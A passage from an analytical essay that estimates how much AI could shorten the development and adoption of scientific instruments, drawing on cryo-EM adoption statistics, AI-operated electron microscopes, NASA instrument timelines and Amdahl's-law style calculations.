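Fermilab's work for Mu2e, an experiment that will look for muons turning directly into electrons, is at an earlier stage. Mu2e needs protons to leave a storage ring at a steady rate. In *Fast Adaptive Neural Control of Resonant Extraction at Fermilab*, Whitbeck, Berlioz and colleagues (2025) compared conventional and machine-learning controllers that they had optimized on simulations, so setup times on the real beam can't be compared yet. Fermilab and its partner laboratories also plan *digital twins*, simulations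 linked to the running accelerators, in which operators could try changes before making them on the real machines.

Operators remain closely involved even where such tools are in daily use. In *Online Deployment and Operational Experience of ML-Based Beam Tuning at the ATLAS*, Ravichandran (2026) describes one such tool at Argonne National Laboratory's ATLAS accelerator near Chicago and stresses that developers need the operators' experience and have to build in all their safety rules.

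### Signs that a calibration ended too early

Pressure to start using an instrument can lead a team to stop calibrating at the first good result. Calibration may be unfinished if daily averages scatter more than the square-root rule predicts, which means something is changing from day to day. It may also be unfinished if the remaining errors vary with temperature, time of year or the direction the instrument points. AI could check for these patterns continuously at almost no cost.

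The clearest sign is a disagreement with a later or independent measurement that is too large for the stated errors. For two results a and b with errors σₐ and σ_b, the team can calculate

z = |a − b| / √(σₐ² + σ_b²).

If the errors are right, z will exceed 3 only about once in 370 comparisons.

Radiometers that measure the Sun's total output failed this test. In the 1990s, scientists settled on a value of 1,365.4 watts per square meter, with an error of 1.3. A radiometer of a new design, launched in 2003 on NASA's SORCE satellite, led to a value of 1,360.8, with an error of 0.5. That gives

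z = 4.6 / √(1.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.3.

The older radiometers had a wide opening in front of the precise one that defined the beam, which let extra light scatter in. More years of data from the same design would not have revealed the error. Physicists found the cause by comparing radiometers with a laboratory standard in vacuum, at the full brightness of sunlight, and published the explanation in 2011, eight years after the launch.

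## Training users and spreading the instrument

A calibrated instrument may still have no users except its builders. Other laboratories need software that turns its readings into results, someone who can run it, and the money or permission to get access to one. They also have to trust its measurements. AI could write much of the software and might run the instrument, so the time it saves depends on which of these needs is delaying the laboratories.

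### When adoption ends

No review or handover marks the end of adoption, so anyone timing it has to choose an endpoint. It could be the builders' first result, the first result by outsiders, the sale of the first commercial unit, or when half of the laboratories that could use the instrument have access to one. Outsiders' results should count only if they are right, so the visitors who got flame temperatures 200 degrees too high had not yet adopted the spectrometer.

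The natural end date for a one-of-a-kind telescope instrument is when outsiders first get a reliable result with it. Access matters more for a device that hundreds of laboratories want, but nobody keeps a list of suitable laboratories, so researchers use substitute measures, such as the number of results in a public database.

*Cryo-electron microscopy* (cryo-EM) shows how far apart the dates can be. It uses an electron microscope to find the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules in frozen samples. A new type of camera, the direct electron detector, made its images much sharper. *New developments in crystallography* notes that no structure released before 2011 had used one, so the clock can start there:

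| Possible end of the clock | Year | Years since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| First structures in near-atomic detail with the new detectors | 2013 | 2 |
| Most newly released cryo-EM maps come from direct detectors | 2016 | 5 |
| The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds three national centers | 2018 | 7 |
| Cryo-EM yields more than half as many structures a year as X-ray crystallography, the older method | 2024 | 13 |

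The start is just as debatable. *The cryo-EM revolution* (Subramaniam, 2019) points out that microscopes capable of atomic detail had been available for two decades, and that people had been developing the analysis methods for three. Some laboratories could therefore add a camera to a microscope they already had. An entirely new instrument would probably spread more slowly.

### Software, manuals and training

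Data-processing software is often late because teams first finish the control software, which the instrument needs to run. Fabricant warns that an instrument has no scientific impact until somebody publishes processed data. He also considers an observer's manual essential, and says software usually needs several rounds of correction before it is fully reliable.

At ESO, the consortium that builds an instrument also supplies its *pipeline*, the software that processes the data, and ESO maintains it afterward. Colless and colleagues found that some pipelines met most users' needs, but others could do only the basic processing because the full scientific analysis was complex. Some instrument teams had written better programs for themselves that other astronomers couldn't get, so those teams could do science that outsiders couldn't, even with the same data.

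The review attributes some of this to pipeline programmers working apart from the rest of the team. Several consortia also complained about ESO's standard programming language, which few programmers know and which keeps out software that astronomers have written in Python. AI could help a lot, since it can translate code and work in an unusual language without having specialized in it. It could also draft the manual and test the pipeline on simulated data while the hardware is still in the workshop. The last corrections would still have to wait, because the review recommends updating the software after commissioning and again after the first outside users report problems.

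Training takes more calendar time than working time. *Best practice*, a guide based on the cryo-EM facility at the Van Andel Institute in Michigan, describes a course in which novices learn the theory, safety rules and basic operation, then practice for 40 hours on the simplest microscope and take a test. Only then can they ask for training on a better one, where they learn to freeze samples, load them and collect data automatically. The 40 hours of practice would fit into one working week, but they would take ten weeks if the microscope were free for a learner only four hours a week.

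Preparing the sample is a separate skill from operating the microscope, and better operation can't make up for a badly purified protein. A cryo-EM sample has to be a thin layer that freezes without forming ice crystals, and the molecules in it should be as alike as possible. Saibil, Grünewald and Stuart (2015), in *A national facility for biological cryo-electron microscopy*, say that even with the best equipment, the sample often limits the detail that can be seen.

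### How cryo-EM spread

Before direct detectors, microscopists recorded images on film or on electronic cameras that first had to turn the electrons into light. Direct detectors skip that step and are fast enough to record a movie. The electron beam makes the molecules drift during an exposure, which blurs the image, but software can realign the movie's frames before adding them up and so remove much of the blur. *Advances in methods for atomic resolution macromolecular structure determination* credits this combination with making near-atomic detail possible and describes the rapid development of new software that followed.

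One of those programs, RELION, dates from 2012. By 2016 scientists were using it for almost 46 percent of new structures, according to Patwardhan (2017), in *Trends in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB)*. The use of direct detectors rose from 47 percent of new entries in 2015 to almost 70 percent in 2016.

Many crystallographers had distrusted electron microscopy for decades. In the interview *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, Helen Saibil recalls that they dismissed it as "blobology", and that one asked whether an image on her screen had gone out of focus. The cryo-EM structures of 2013 and 2014 resolved details of 3 to 4 ångströms (0.3 to 0.4 nanometers), enough to trace the atomic structure. By then the leading programs for refining X-ray structures also worked with cryo-EM maps, so crystallographers could check the results with tools they knew.

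Formal rules took longer. Saibil and colleagues still listed validation among the unsolved problems, and *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* includes data up to December 2023. Scientists evidently started using the method before they completely agreed on it, and they were still working out how to check its results some twelve years after the detectors arrived.

Saibil and colleagues wrote that the best microscopes and detectors were becoming too expensive for most laboratories to buy and run, and that they strained the buildings and engineering staff of most universities. The United Kingdom therefore planned a national facility at the Diamond synchrotron near Oxford, with two top microscopes, equipment for preparing samples, training courses and support staff day and night.

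The three American centers offer free microscope time and training. *Unraveling atomic complexity from frozen samples* describes them and another network founded in 2020 for *cryo-tomography*, which images molecules inside cells. Even with such centers, *Practices for running a research-oriented shared cryo-EM facility* calls access to the best microscopes a bottleneck because of cost and a shortage of experts.

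RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* and the matching X-ray counts from RCSB PDB show what came out of all this:

| Year | New cryo-EM structures | New X-ray structures |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 67 | 8,141 |
| 2013 | 119 | 8,705 |
| 2016 | 412 | 9,921 |
| 2018 | 882 | 9,853 |
| 2020 | 2,386 | 11,194 |
| 2022 | 4,104 | 9,818 |
| 2024 | 5,789 | 9,196 |
| 2025 | 7,240 | 10,084 |

If a yearly count grows from N₁ to N₂ in T years, its doubling time is

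T × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁).

From 2013 to 2022, the count doubled about every 21 months. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, it takes about 44 months to double. Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, see no sign of a plateau yet, and the yearly increase is still growing.

These counts overstate how fast the number of users grew. One set of images can yield several structures, and better software and faster data collection let each laboratory produce more. In 2016 the number of new maps in the EMDB, their public archive, rose by two-thirds, while the number of publications reporting them rose by only a quarter.

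Patwardhan's figures on who published cryo-EM work are better evidence of adoption. Five countries had at least five cryo-EM publications in 2010, and 15 did in 2016. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which developed RELION, dominated the early high-resolution work. It published 14 papers with structures better than 4 ångströms in 2015 and 15 in 2016, so almost all of the growth in such papers in 2016 came from other institutes.

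Patwardhan also extended the growth curve and expected the archive to reach about 10,000 maps by 2020. According to Flatt (2026), in *EMDB Surpasses 10,000 Entries in a Year*, it reached that number in 2019, after 17 years, and added another 10,000 in 2025 alone. A curve like this can predict how an instrument will spread only once it has begun to spread, so it can't help with a newly built one.

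### A pipetting robot

A simple device can also take years to reach other laboratories. SEED Biosciences, which grew out of the Swiss university EPFL, makes a robot that dispenses cells one at a time. Co-founder Eric Meurville says in EPFL's *Why do scientific discovery take so long to reach the general public?* that the technology "isn't really all that complicated", but the robot took seven years to reach the market, in 2020.

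If so, the design probably didn't take most of the seven years. EPFL doesn't say how long each stage took, but it describes the usual route from laboratory to market. Inventors build and test several rounds of prototypes, show them to possible customers and investors, and either license the idea or start a company. AI could shorten the redesign between prototypes, and perhaps the market research, but it can't make customers try the device sooner.

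PerkinElmer's six to 24 months looks much faster, but an established company already has a factory, a sales force and customers. Both periods end at the first sale, which doesn't show how many laboratories went on to use a pipetting robot, so they aren't directly comparable with the cryo-EM counts. Direct detectors went on sale early in their adoption, before most of the method's critics had accepted it.

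### Microscopes that AI operates

Users might not need 40 hours of practice if an instrument could run itself. In September 2026 a Shanghai company, Kexue Beijixing, announced the AiSEM F1, which it calls the first scanning electron microscope with AI as its main operator. Scanning electron microscopes sweep a narrow electron beam across a surface to build up an image point by point.

The company claims that the AiSEM F1 can image 38 samples in about five and a half hours after one instruction. *电镜也能“自己干活”？* (上海科技, 2026), a report on the launch, says that one demonstration produced 304 usable images in 313 minutes, or eight images and just over eight minutes per sample. *让电镜自己“上班”* (张, 2026), a profile of the company's founder, Pan Yu, says that an engineer needs five to 30 minutes per sample, sometimes longer. Pan compares the instrument's speed to that of a very skilled operator. The main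 advantage is therefore that the operator can load the samples in the evening and leave the instrument to run unattended.

Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the microscope, but Pan has been open about its weaknesses. When a user asked for pictures of carbon nanotubes, the AI couldn't recognize them or determine where to search. Its first attempt went badly, but it improved after people corrected it several times. Pan admits that it still can't always choose the right area to image, compares it to a fresh graduate, and says it needs trials on many more materials.

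He also describes a demonstration in which a child bumped into the machine. The AI noticed stripes in the image, suspected a disturbance and suggested retaking the image, although nobody had told it to look for stripes. We can't tell from one such story how often the AI would miss a fault.

A second Chinese system, Aeye-1, runs a transmission electron microscope, which sends the beam through a very thin sample. China Daily (2026) reports that it can analyze 168 samples and take more than 4,000 images a day, and that two weeks of its work equal a year of manual operation. That would make it about 26 times as productive. The better-known figure, "more than 300 times", refers to processing the images. An expert panel convened by an industry federation reviewed the system in May 2026. That is better evidence than a launch event, but it is not a published comparison with trained operators. The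 reported tests covered only one class of material, molecular sieves.

Academic groups describe their methods in more detail. *AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates an existing Hitachi microscope in Toronto. The user loads the samples, switches on the beam, marks each sample on a photograph and sets the number of images. The program then aligns the beam, focuses and chooses where to zoom in, even on a material it hasn't imaged before. On six regions from two catalyst samples, it found more varied and rarer structures than random selection did. But random selection is a weak baseline, and the team didn't compare the program with an experienced microscopist.

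Visiting researchers at Berkeley Lab's Molecular Foundry face a steep learning curve, and there are too few expert operators to keep up with the equipment, according to AZoM's *DOE Facility Automates Nanoscale Material Characterization Using Electron Microscopy* (2026). In *TEM Agent* (2025), Wall, Pattison and colleagues connected a commercial language model to the laboratory's microscope. A user describes an experiment in plain language, and the model carries it out by combining actions the staff have already programmed. In *EAA* (2026), Banerjee, Wojcik and colleagues demonstrated a similar agent on an X-ray beamline at Argonne National Laboratory, where it focused the optics and searched for features a user had described in words. It is still unclear how many hours of training these agents save.

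The most thorough test comes from Zeiss, another microscope manufacturer. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) reports results for 105 versions of an AI agent on 53 tasks for an X-ray microscope. Nearly every working version could do simple things such as moving an axis, but most failed several of the long tasks, which combined setup, imaging, analysis and a safe shutdown.

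They also checked whether an agent's design could predict which tasks it would pass. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.78 for familiar tasks and 0.55 for new ones. A facility that chooses an agent by its test results therefore can't be sure that agent will be the best one for the next visitor's sample.

In successful runs on real hardware, the agent centered a plastic test object, measured it, scanned it and found its internal defects. Counting the defects was the least reliable step, because the agent had to write new analysis code each time. The selected versions used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, so newer models would probably fail less often.

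### Training or access?

AI operators could replace most user training if they become reliable on unfamiliar samples. But would instruments then spread much faster? That depends on how a laboratory gets access. The months in this table are invented, but the order of steps is typical:

| Step | Laboratory buys its own | Researcher visits a shared facility |
|---|---|---|
| Getting funding or microscope time | 12 | 2 |
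| Delivery and installation | 9 | 0 |
| Training | 3 | 3 |
| Checking results against a known sample | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 6 |

Removing the training saves the buyer 11 percent of the time and the visitor half. The steps in the buyer's first two rows take a long time because acquiring an expensive instrument involves more than ordering it. *Advanced Research Instrumentation and Facilities* (National Academies, 2006) describes universities combining several sources of money for instruments that cost over $2 million, finding or renovating a suitable room, and committing to years of upkeep. Such instruments often need technical staff with doctorates. An AI operator could reduce the need for these staff, but people would still have to do repairs, such as fixing the vacuum pumps.

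If anyone could use a top microscope without training, more people would apply for time on it, and visitors might wait longer. AI could make room for some of them by running microscopes that now sit idle at night. The best cryo-EM microscopes have less idle time to fill, since Saibil and colleagues already described continuous, unattended data collection in 2015. Access stayed scarce for years afterward, which suggests that automating an expensive instrument's operation isn't enough to spread it quickly.

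How quickly AI reaches laboratories depends largely on whether it comes with a new machine. A laboratory has to buy an AiSEM F1, whereas the Toronto and Berkeley systems run on microscopes the laboratories already had. Software for existing instruments could spread within months if manufacturers let outside programs control the instruments. It would help most with common, fairly cheap instruments, because many laboratories own one but have few people who can use it well.

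Users also need to know what the AI did. Zhang and colleagues' program can pick regions to image in two ways. One looks for rare structures, so its images overrepresent them, while the other keeps the proportions roughly right. An average particle size calculated from the first kind of image could be wrong even if the microscope worked perfectly. Avoiding this mistake takes much less than 40 hours of training, but users have to know enough to ask which method the program used.

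## Estimating how much time AI would save

No single speed-up factor fits every stage of instrument development. AI might replace most of a user's training, but it can do almost nothing to shorten the time a mirror takes to cool. Estimating the time saved on a whole instrument therefore requires working out how AI would affect each stage, then combining the results.

### The procedure

The calculation starts from a timeline with its critical path marked:

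1. List the stretches of the critical path and the calendar time t that each one takes.
2. Label each stretch by what limits it: thinking, processing, queueing, collecting data or deciding.
3. Estimate the *compressible share* c of each stretch, the fraction of its calendar time that faster thinking would shorten.
4. Choose a speed-up factor s for that share, meaning its old duration divided by its new one.
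5. Add up the new durations.
6. Put the new durations into the schedule and trace the critical path again.

The sum in the fifth step is

T = Σ t (1 − c + c/s).

For example, a ten-month stretch with a compressible share of 0.6 contains six months of thinking. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the stretch takes 10 × (0.4 + 0.06) = 4.6 months.

The event that ended a stretch usually shows which label fits:

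| Limit | What ended the stretch | Example | Likely value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Someone finished a calculation, drawing or program | Optical design | High |
| Processing | A machine, furnace or chamber finished | Cooling a mirror | Near zero |
| Queueing | Another customer's job finished | A base plate waiting for the milling machine | Near zero |
| Collecting data | The team had enough readings | Tracking a radiometer's drift | Low, unless better analysis reduces the readings needed |
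| Deciding | Someone signed an approval | Choosing which instruments to fund | Low, though AI can prepare the documents |

Many stretches mix several limits and are best split up. Where the records don't allow that, the next best option is to run the calculation twice, with a low and a high value of c.

The sum leaves out the time people need to check AI's work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for chip design but adds a term for that time. The amount of checking depends partly on the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of dependent steps, in which the gain from AI depends on both how many steps suit AI and whether those steps are next to one another.

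Suppose a design consists of eight tasks that take a person five days each. AI can do five of them in half a day each, but a person needs two days to check the work whenever AI hands it over. If AI's five tasks are consecutive, the design takes 15 + 2.5 + 2 = 19.5 days instead of 40. If the person's three tasks split AI's tasks into four groups, the person has to check four times and the design takes 25.5 days. It can make sense to give AI a task that people do better if that joins two groups into one, because this removes a check.

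Tracing the critical path again can greatly change the estimate. For FORS1, the sum gives a saving of about 16 months from halving the design time, but the real saving would have been at most four months, because the instrument would have had to wait for its telescope.

### An estimate from NASA's averages

The averages from Ringler and colleagues are 20.0 months from the start of preliminary design to the critical design review (CDR) and 22.6 months from there to delivery. The simplest estimate treats everything before the CDR as thinking and everything after it as incompressible. If AI made design ten times as fast, an instrument would take

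20.0 / 10 + 22.6 = 24.6 months

instead of 42.6, which is 1.7 times as fast. With instantaneous design it would take 22.6 months, or 1.9 times as fast.

Amodei assumes that powerful AI could absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. In this estimate, the difference between 10 and 100 is worth less than two months. The compressible share matters much more. If a fraction C of the whole timeline is compressible, then however fast the thinking becomes, the speed-up factor can't exceed

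1 / (1 − C).

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI agents, where the novel part still needs human thought and doesn't speed up. For the NASA averages, C is 20.0 / 42.6, or 47 percent. A tenfold speed-up would require C to be at least 90 percent.

Some of the work after the CDR is thinking too, such as diagnosing faults and analyzing test data. Suppose it makes up a third of those 22.6 months, slightly more than the three weeks in eleven that analysis took in the repair example. If AI also did that third ten times as fast, the later stages would take

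22.6 × (2/3 + 1/30) = 15.8 months,

and the whole instrument 17.8 months, which is 2.4 times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up would mean delivering the instrument in 4.3 months. Even if design took no time, everything after the CDR would have to go 5.3 times as fast, including the glassmaking, the wait for custom chips and the vacuum tests.

### Changing the assumptions

The first estimate overstates how much design time AI would save. Before the CDR, teams also build prototypes, wait for staff and hold reviews, so c is certainly below 1. The estimate may understate the savings in the later stages, because a better design could prevent some of the repairs. The planned time from CDR to delivery was 15.1 months. If better design removed the whole overrun, it would save about as much time as doing a third of the later work ten times as fast.

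| Assumption | Months to CDR | Months after CDR | Total | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's record | 20.0 | 22.6 | 42.6 | 1.0 |
| 60% of design is thinking, ten times as fast | 9.2 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 1.3 |
| All of design ten times as fast | 2.0 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| Instantaneous design | 0 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 1.9 |
| Design and a third of later work ten times as fast | 2.0 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 2.4 |
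| Design ten times as fast, no overrun after the CDR | 2.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| No overrun, and a third of the remaining later work ten times as fast | 2.0 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 3.4 |

The type of instrument makes surprisingly little difference. Ringler and colleagues also break the durations down for four types, though some of these averages rest on only a few instruments:

| Type | Months to CDR | Months after CDR | Total with design ten times as fast | Speed-up factor |
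|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive optical, such as cameras | 20.2 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Active optical, such as laser altimeters | 23.5 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 1.7 |
| X-ray | 16.8 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| Mass measurement | 17.0 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

The speed-up factor depends more on where the measured period ends. NASA's missions took 64.1 months on average from the start of preliminary design to launch. Saving 18 months of design would cut that to 46.1 months, a speed-up factor of 1.4. This assumes the spacecraft is also ready 18 months sooner. Including the wait for approval before design or for adoption after launch would lower the factor further, unless AI shortened those waits too.

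These figures assume the averages describe a single chain of work, with nothing done in parallel. The study's milestones can't show whether a detector or a spacecraft would have become the new bottleneck, so the speed-up factors are upper limits under these assumptions.

Wang gets a similar range for chips. In one hypothetical project that ends with a tested and qualified chip, specification and circuit description take 15 percent of the time, verification and debugging 35, integration and physical checks 20, fabrication 20 and final qualification 10. In the most optimistic scenario, specification and circuit description become eight times as fast and verification and debugging four times, but the whole project becomes only twice as fast. In the cautious scenario, it becomes 1.16 times as fast. The two calculations use the same formula and both depend on assumed inputs, so their agreement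 is weak evidence. But Wang's does show that the overall speedup can be small even when fabrication takes only a fifth of the time.

### Time per instrument and instruments per year

So far the estimate has been about the time one instrument takes. AI could also increase the number of instruments that people finish each year, and the two quantities can move independently. In a steady state,

instruments finished per year = instruments in progress / years each one takes.

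An agency with 36 instruments in progress, each taking 42.6 months (3.55 years), finishes about ten a year. If the agency was limited to 36 by a shortage of designers, AI might let it run 108 at once. It would then finish about 30 a year, though each would still take 42.6 months. In the same way, a factory can ship one mirror segment a day although each segment takes far longer to make.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law as the counterpoint to Amdahl's. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. AI design labor could have a similar effect on instruments if workshops, test chambers and budgets grew with the number of projects. Otherwise, queues would grow and each instrument would take longer.

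Running more projects at once benefits scientists who need unrelated instruments. An astronomer who needs a spectrograph and a biologist who needs a microscope can both get theirs in the same year. Parallel projects can also shorten the wait for a single instrument if several teams build rival versions and users need only one that works. If the teams' finishing dates varied independently with a standard deviation of eight months, the first of ten teams would finish about a year ahead of the average, but funding all ten would be expensive.

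Parallel projects help little when one instrument needs results from another. The team behind the second Pan-STARRS telescope, for example, could use an alignment method and design changes that came from running the first. Suppose a field needs four generations of an instrument, and each one has to reach delivery before designers know what the next should measure. The four take

4 × 42.6 = 170 months,

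or more than 14 years. Ten such fields running side by side would produce 40 instruments in that time, but none of them would get its fourth generation any sooner. Tenfold faster design would help, because it shortens each link in the chain, and would bring the total down to 98 months.

Even that is optimistic, because scientists need data from one generation before they can specify the next. If commissioning, observing and interpretation take two years between generations, the original total is 242 months and the faster total is 170, so the speed-up factor falls from 1.7 to 1.4. A team can save some of the two years by guessing what the data will show and starting the next design early, but it may have to redo that design.

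### What the forecasts assume

The estimates above seem to conflict with forecasts of a century of progress in a decade or less. But the forecasters have considered physical limits, and much of the disagreement is over four premises.

Amodei and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* both assume that **AI will be able to do nearly all the desk work**. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. Instrument design includes both. A simulator can score an optical layout, but there is no such score for the choice of what a shared telescope instrument should measure. If the gap persists, it lowers c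 more for the concept stage than for detailed design.

**Physical work sets a minimum time.** All of them accept this in some form. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. Instruments are one reason he expects discovery in biology to speed up tenfold rather than a hundredfold. He expects experiments and hardware design to involve some delay and to need a certain number of rounds that reasoning can't eliminate. He is very skeptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, partly because that would require getting the design of microscopes and laboratory facilities right the first time.

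In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for experiments and equipment slowing research, which gives 10,000. Since they expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, the allowance makes little difference to their conclusion.

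The instrument estimate suggests that an allowance of this kind misrepresents the problem. More effort mostly raises s, and raising s above 10 saves almost no additional time. No amount of extra thinking can make up for the 22.6 months after the CDR unless it changes c or shortens the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would, through better experiments, simulation and robots, so for instruments their conclusion depends on those arguments rather than on the factor of ten.

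**Progress elsewhere will make up for slow fields.** MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't set its pace. They expect smaller gains in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy physics. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because computers can check the results.

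This may already be happening in mathematics. DeBardeleben describes a public table that lists the largest known network for each combination of connections per point and maximum distance between points. By October 7, 2026, researchers had set 192 records that year, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. The search runs entirely on a computer, so c is close to 1. DeBardeleben notes that the table doesn't prove AI caused the increase in records.

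Whether an average is the right measure depends on how fields rely on each other. Suppose theory becomes 100 times as fast and instrument building 1.7 times. The average of the two is about 51. But if every advance needs equal amounts of time for theory and for a new instrument, one after the other, it becomes only

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1.7) ≈ 3.3

times as fast. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar argument about the economy, in which people still have to do the tasks that computers can't. Such tasks are "weak links", and growth speeds up a lot only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Nobody seems to have measured which picture fits science better. It probably varies by field.

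In response to the problem of chains, Amodei says he thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so people and AI can work on them in parallel. He adds that some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. In such cases what was missing was an idea, so coming up with ideas faster would have saved decades.

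Amodei's forecast is about the number of discoveries per year, so it doesn't require each instrument to take a tenth of the time. At 24.6 months each, almost five generations of an instrument fit into a decade, and at 17.8 months almost seven. A century at the old pace has room for 28, although few fields have nearly that many. The forecast can therefore be right even if no instrument is developed more than two or three times faster, as long as little of the progress depends on long chains of successive instruments. Biology instruments may also take less time to develop than the NASA figures suggest, because laboratory instruments are usually smaller than space instruments and established companies can develop some of them within a year or two.

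Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. The instrument records partly support this. ESO's decisions about the VLT and its instruments took up 43 months of FORS1's early timeline, and the finished TEMPO spectrometer took another 52 months to get a place on a satellite and reach orbit. Using AI for design wouldn't have shortened either period by much.

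They also accuse many AI company leaders of ignoring such limits, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. That isn't quite fair, since the essay includes laws, habits and government behavior among its five limits. The writers differ more in how much weight they give these limits. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most obstacles over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions will lag behind, but treat this mainly as a source of danger rather than as something that slows technology.

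Kapoor and colleagues think people who find a bottleneck should also ask how to ease it. If clinical trials limit how quickly new drugs reach patients, for example, the next question is whether changes such as more testing by computer or different regulation would make trials faster. The same approach works for instruments. ECOSTRESS had a place on the International Space Station from the start, and NASA could have tried to book a host satellite for TEMPO earlier. That might have saved more time than any design software, though NASA would have risked paying for a satellite that had to wait for a late instrument.

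### Simulation, robots and simpler instruments

An optimist could object that this method assumes new projects will go through the same stages as past ones, when a sufficiently capable AI might avoid the slow stages. It could try to do this in three main ways.

With better simulation, people would need fewer rounds of building, testing and repair. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. Avoiding another fabrication run saves months, so a slower but more thorough check before ordering can shorten the whole project. For the NASA instruments, removing the entire overrun after the CDR would raise the speed-up factor from 1.7 to 2.5. People would still have to wait for the parts, assemble them and test them once.

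Simulation also depends on past measurements. DeBardeleben notes that it can rule out many candidates before an experiment, but that its models and parameters need checking against the world. New instruments are especially hard to simulate because they use new parts or work in conditions that nobody has measured. An AI could simulate the tenth copy of a cold telescope with much more confidence than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that simulation could replace experiments altogether in parts of biochemistry and materials science, but it can't replace an instrument built to measure something that the simulation needs as an input.

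Robots could take over some of the work with hands. A person who works 40 hours a week leaves the bench empty for the other 128, so a robot that matched the person's pace around the clock would finish 4.2 times as fast. Suppose the 22.6 months after the CDR are one-third thinking, one-third hands-on work and one-third waiting for suppliers or physical processes. With thinking ten times as fast and hands-on work 4.2 times as fast, they shrink to

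7.5/10 + 7.5/4.2 + 7.5 ≈ 10.1 months.

Tenfold faster design saves another two months, bringing the total saved to 12.1 months and the speed-up factor to 3.5. More than 60 percent of the remaining time is spent waiting. Robots could also shorten some of the waiting if suppliers used them too, but they can't make glass cool faster, and many vacuum tests already run through the night.

Laboratories in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out have existed for years. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them back to Eve, which screened possible drugs by repeating one kind of test on many compounds and using each set of results to choose what to test next. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to be most useful where people can standardize the samples, procedures and instruments, and less useful for unique observations and large facilities. Building a new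 instrument is closer to the second case, since the assembler may be handling each part for the first time. King believes that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the main remaining problem is combining them, although he thinks people are still better at the unwritten know-how of experiments.

General-purpose robots would change this. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that the robots of early 2025 had the dexterity of an extremely drunk person but were improving rapidly. They expect that people will have to help build the first really capable ones, so robots would spread gradually at first and then faster. It would be risky to assume that robots will be able to align the mirrors of an instrument started next year, but an estimate for the 2030s should include a scenario in which they can.

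AI might also find a simpler way to make the same measurement. NASA instruments under 10 kilograms took 35 months on average, compared with 69 for those over 500 kilograms, so going from the heaviest group to the lightest would roughly halve the time. Similarly, instruments that use under 10 watts took 36 months, compared with 57 for those that use over 100. The lightest instruments spent about 20 months before the CDR and 15 after it. If design were ten times faster, they would take about 17 months, a quarter of the time for the heaviest ones.

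But small instruments often can't do the same job. A telescope with half the diameter collects a quarter of the light, so it needs at least four times the exposure to record a faint star equally well, and it resolves only half as much fine detail. Better design can't change that for a telescope with a single mirror. The best hope is a different principle of measurement or a small addition to existing equipment. For example, laboratories could fit direct electron detectors to microscopes they already had, and they published near-atomic structures within about two years.

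What if all three worked at once? Take a light instrument with 20 months of design done ten times as fast, and divide its 15 later months into the same thirds as before. The total is

20/10 + 5/10 + 5/4.2 + 5 ≈ 8.7 months.

That is 4.9 times as fast as the average NASA instrument, and nearly eight times as fast as the heaviest group. Better simulation could speed it up further by avoiding repairs. So a tenfold speed-up isn't impossible, but it would require a smaller instrument, capable robots, few mistakes and suppliers who deliver quickly. AI design labor alone might make the instrument smaller, though not reliably, and it wouldn't provide the other three.

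### A checklist for claims that AI shortened a development

Companies and laboratories will probably announce many more instruments that AI helped them develop in record time. These questions help to work out how much time AI really saved:

1. What started the clock, and what stopped it? The old and new durations must cover the same events. Ask for calendar dates, and check whether the count includes the concept work and the first use by outsiders.

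2. What is the comparison? The actual duration of a similar instrument is best. An engineer's guess at how long the work would have taken is weaker, and an old plan can mislead in either direction because plans are usually too short.

3. What does the number measure? Wang mentions a 40- to 60-fold speed-up in calculating the masks for making chips, which doesn't make the wafers move through the factory any faster. In another example, researchers proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the test items for some chips. The saving in test time could be quite different, since some tests take much longer than others.

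4. Was the faster task on the critical path? If the next task started no earlier than it would have anyway, AI saved effort but no calendar time. The date on which the slowest part arrived is often enough to settle this.

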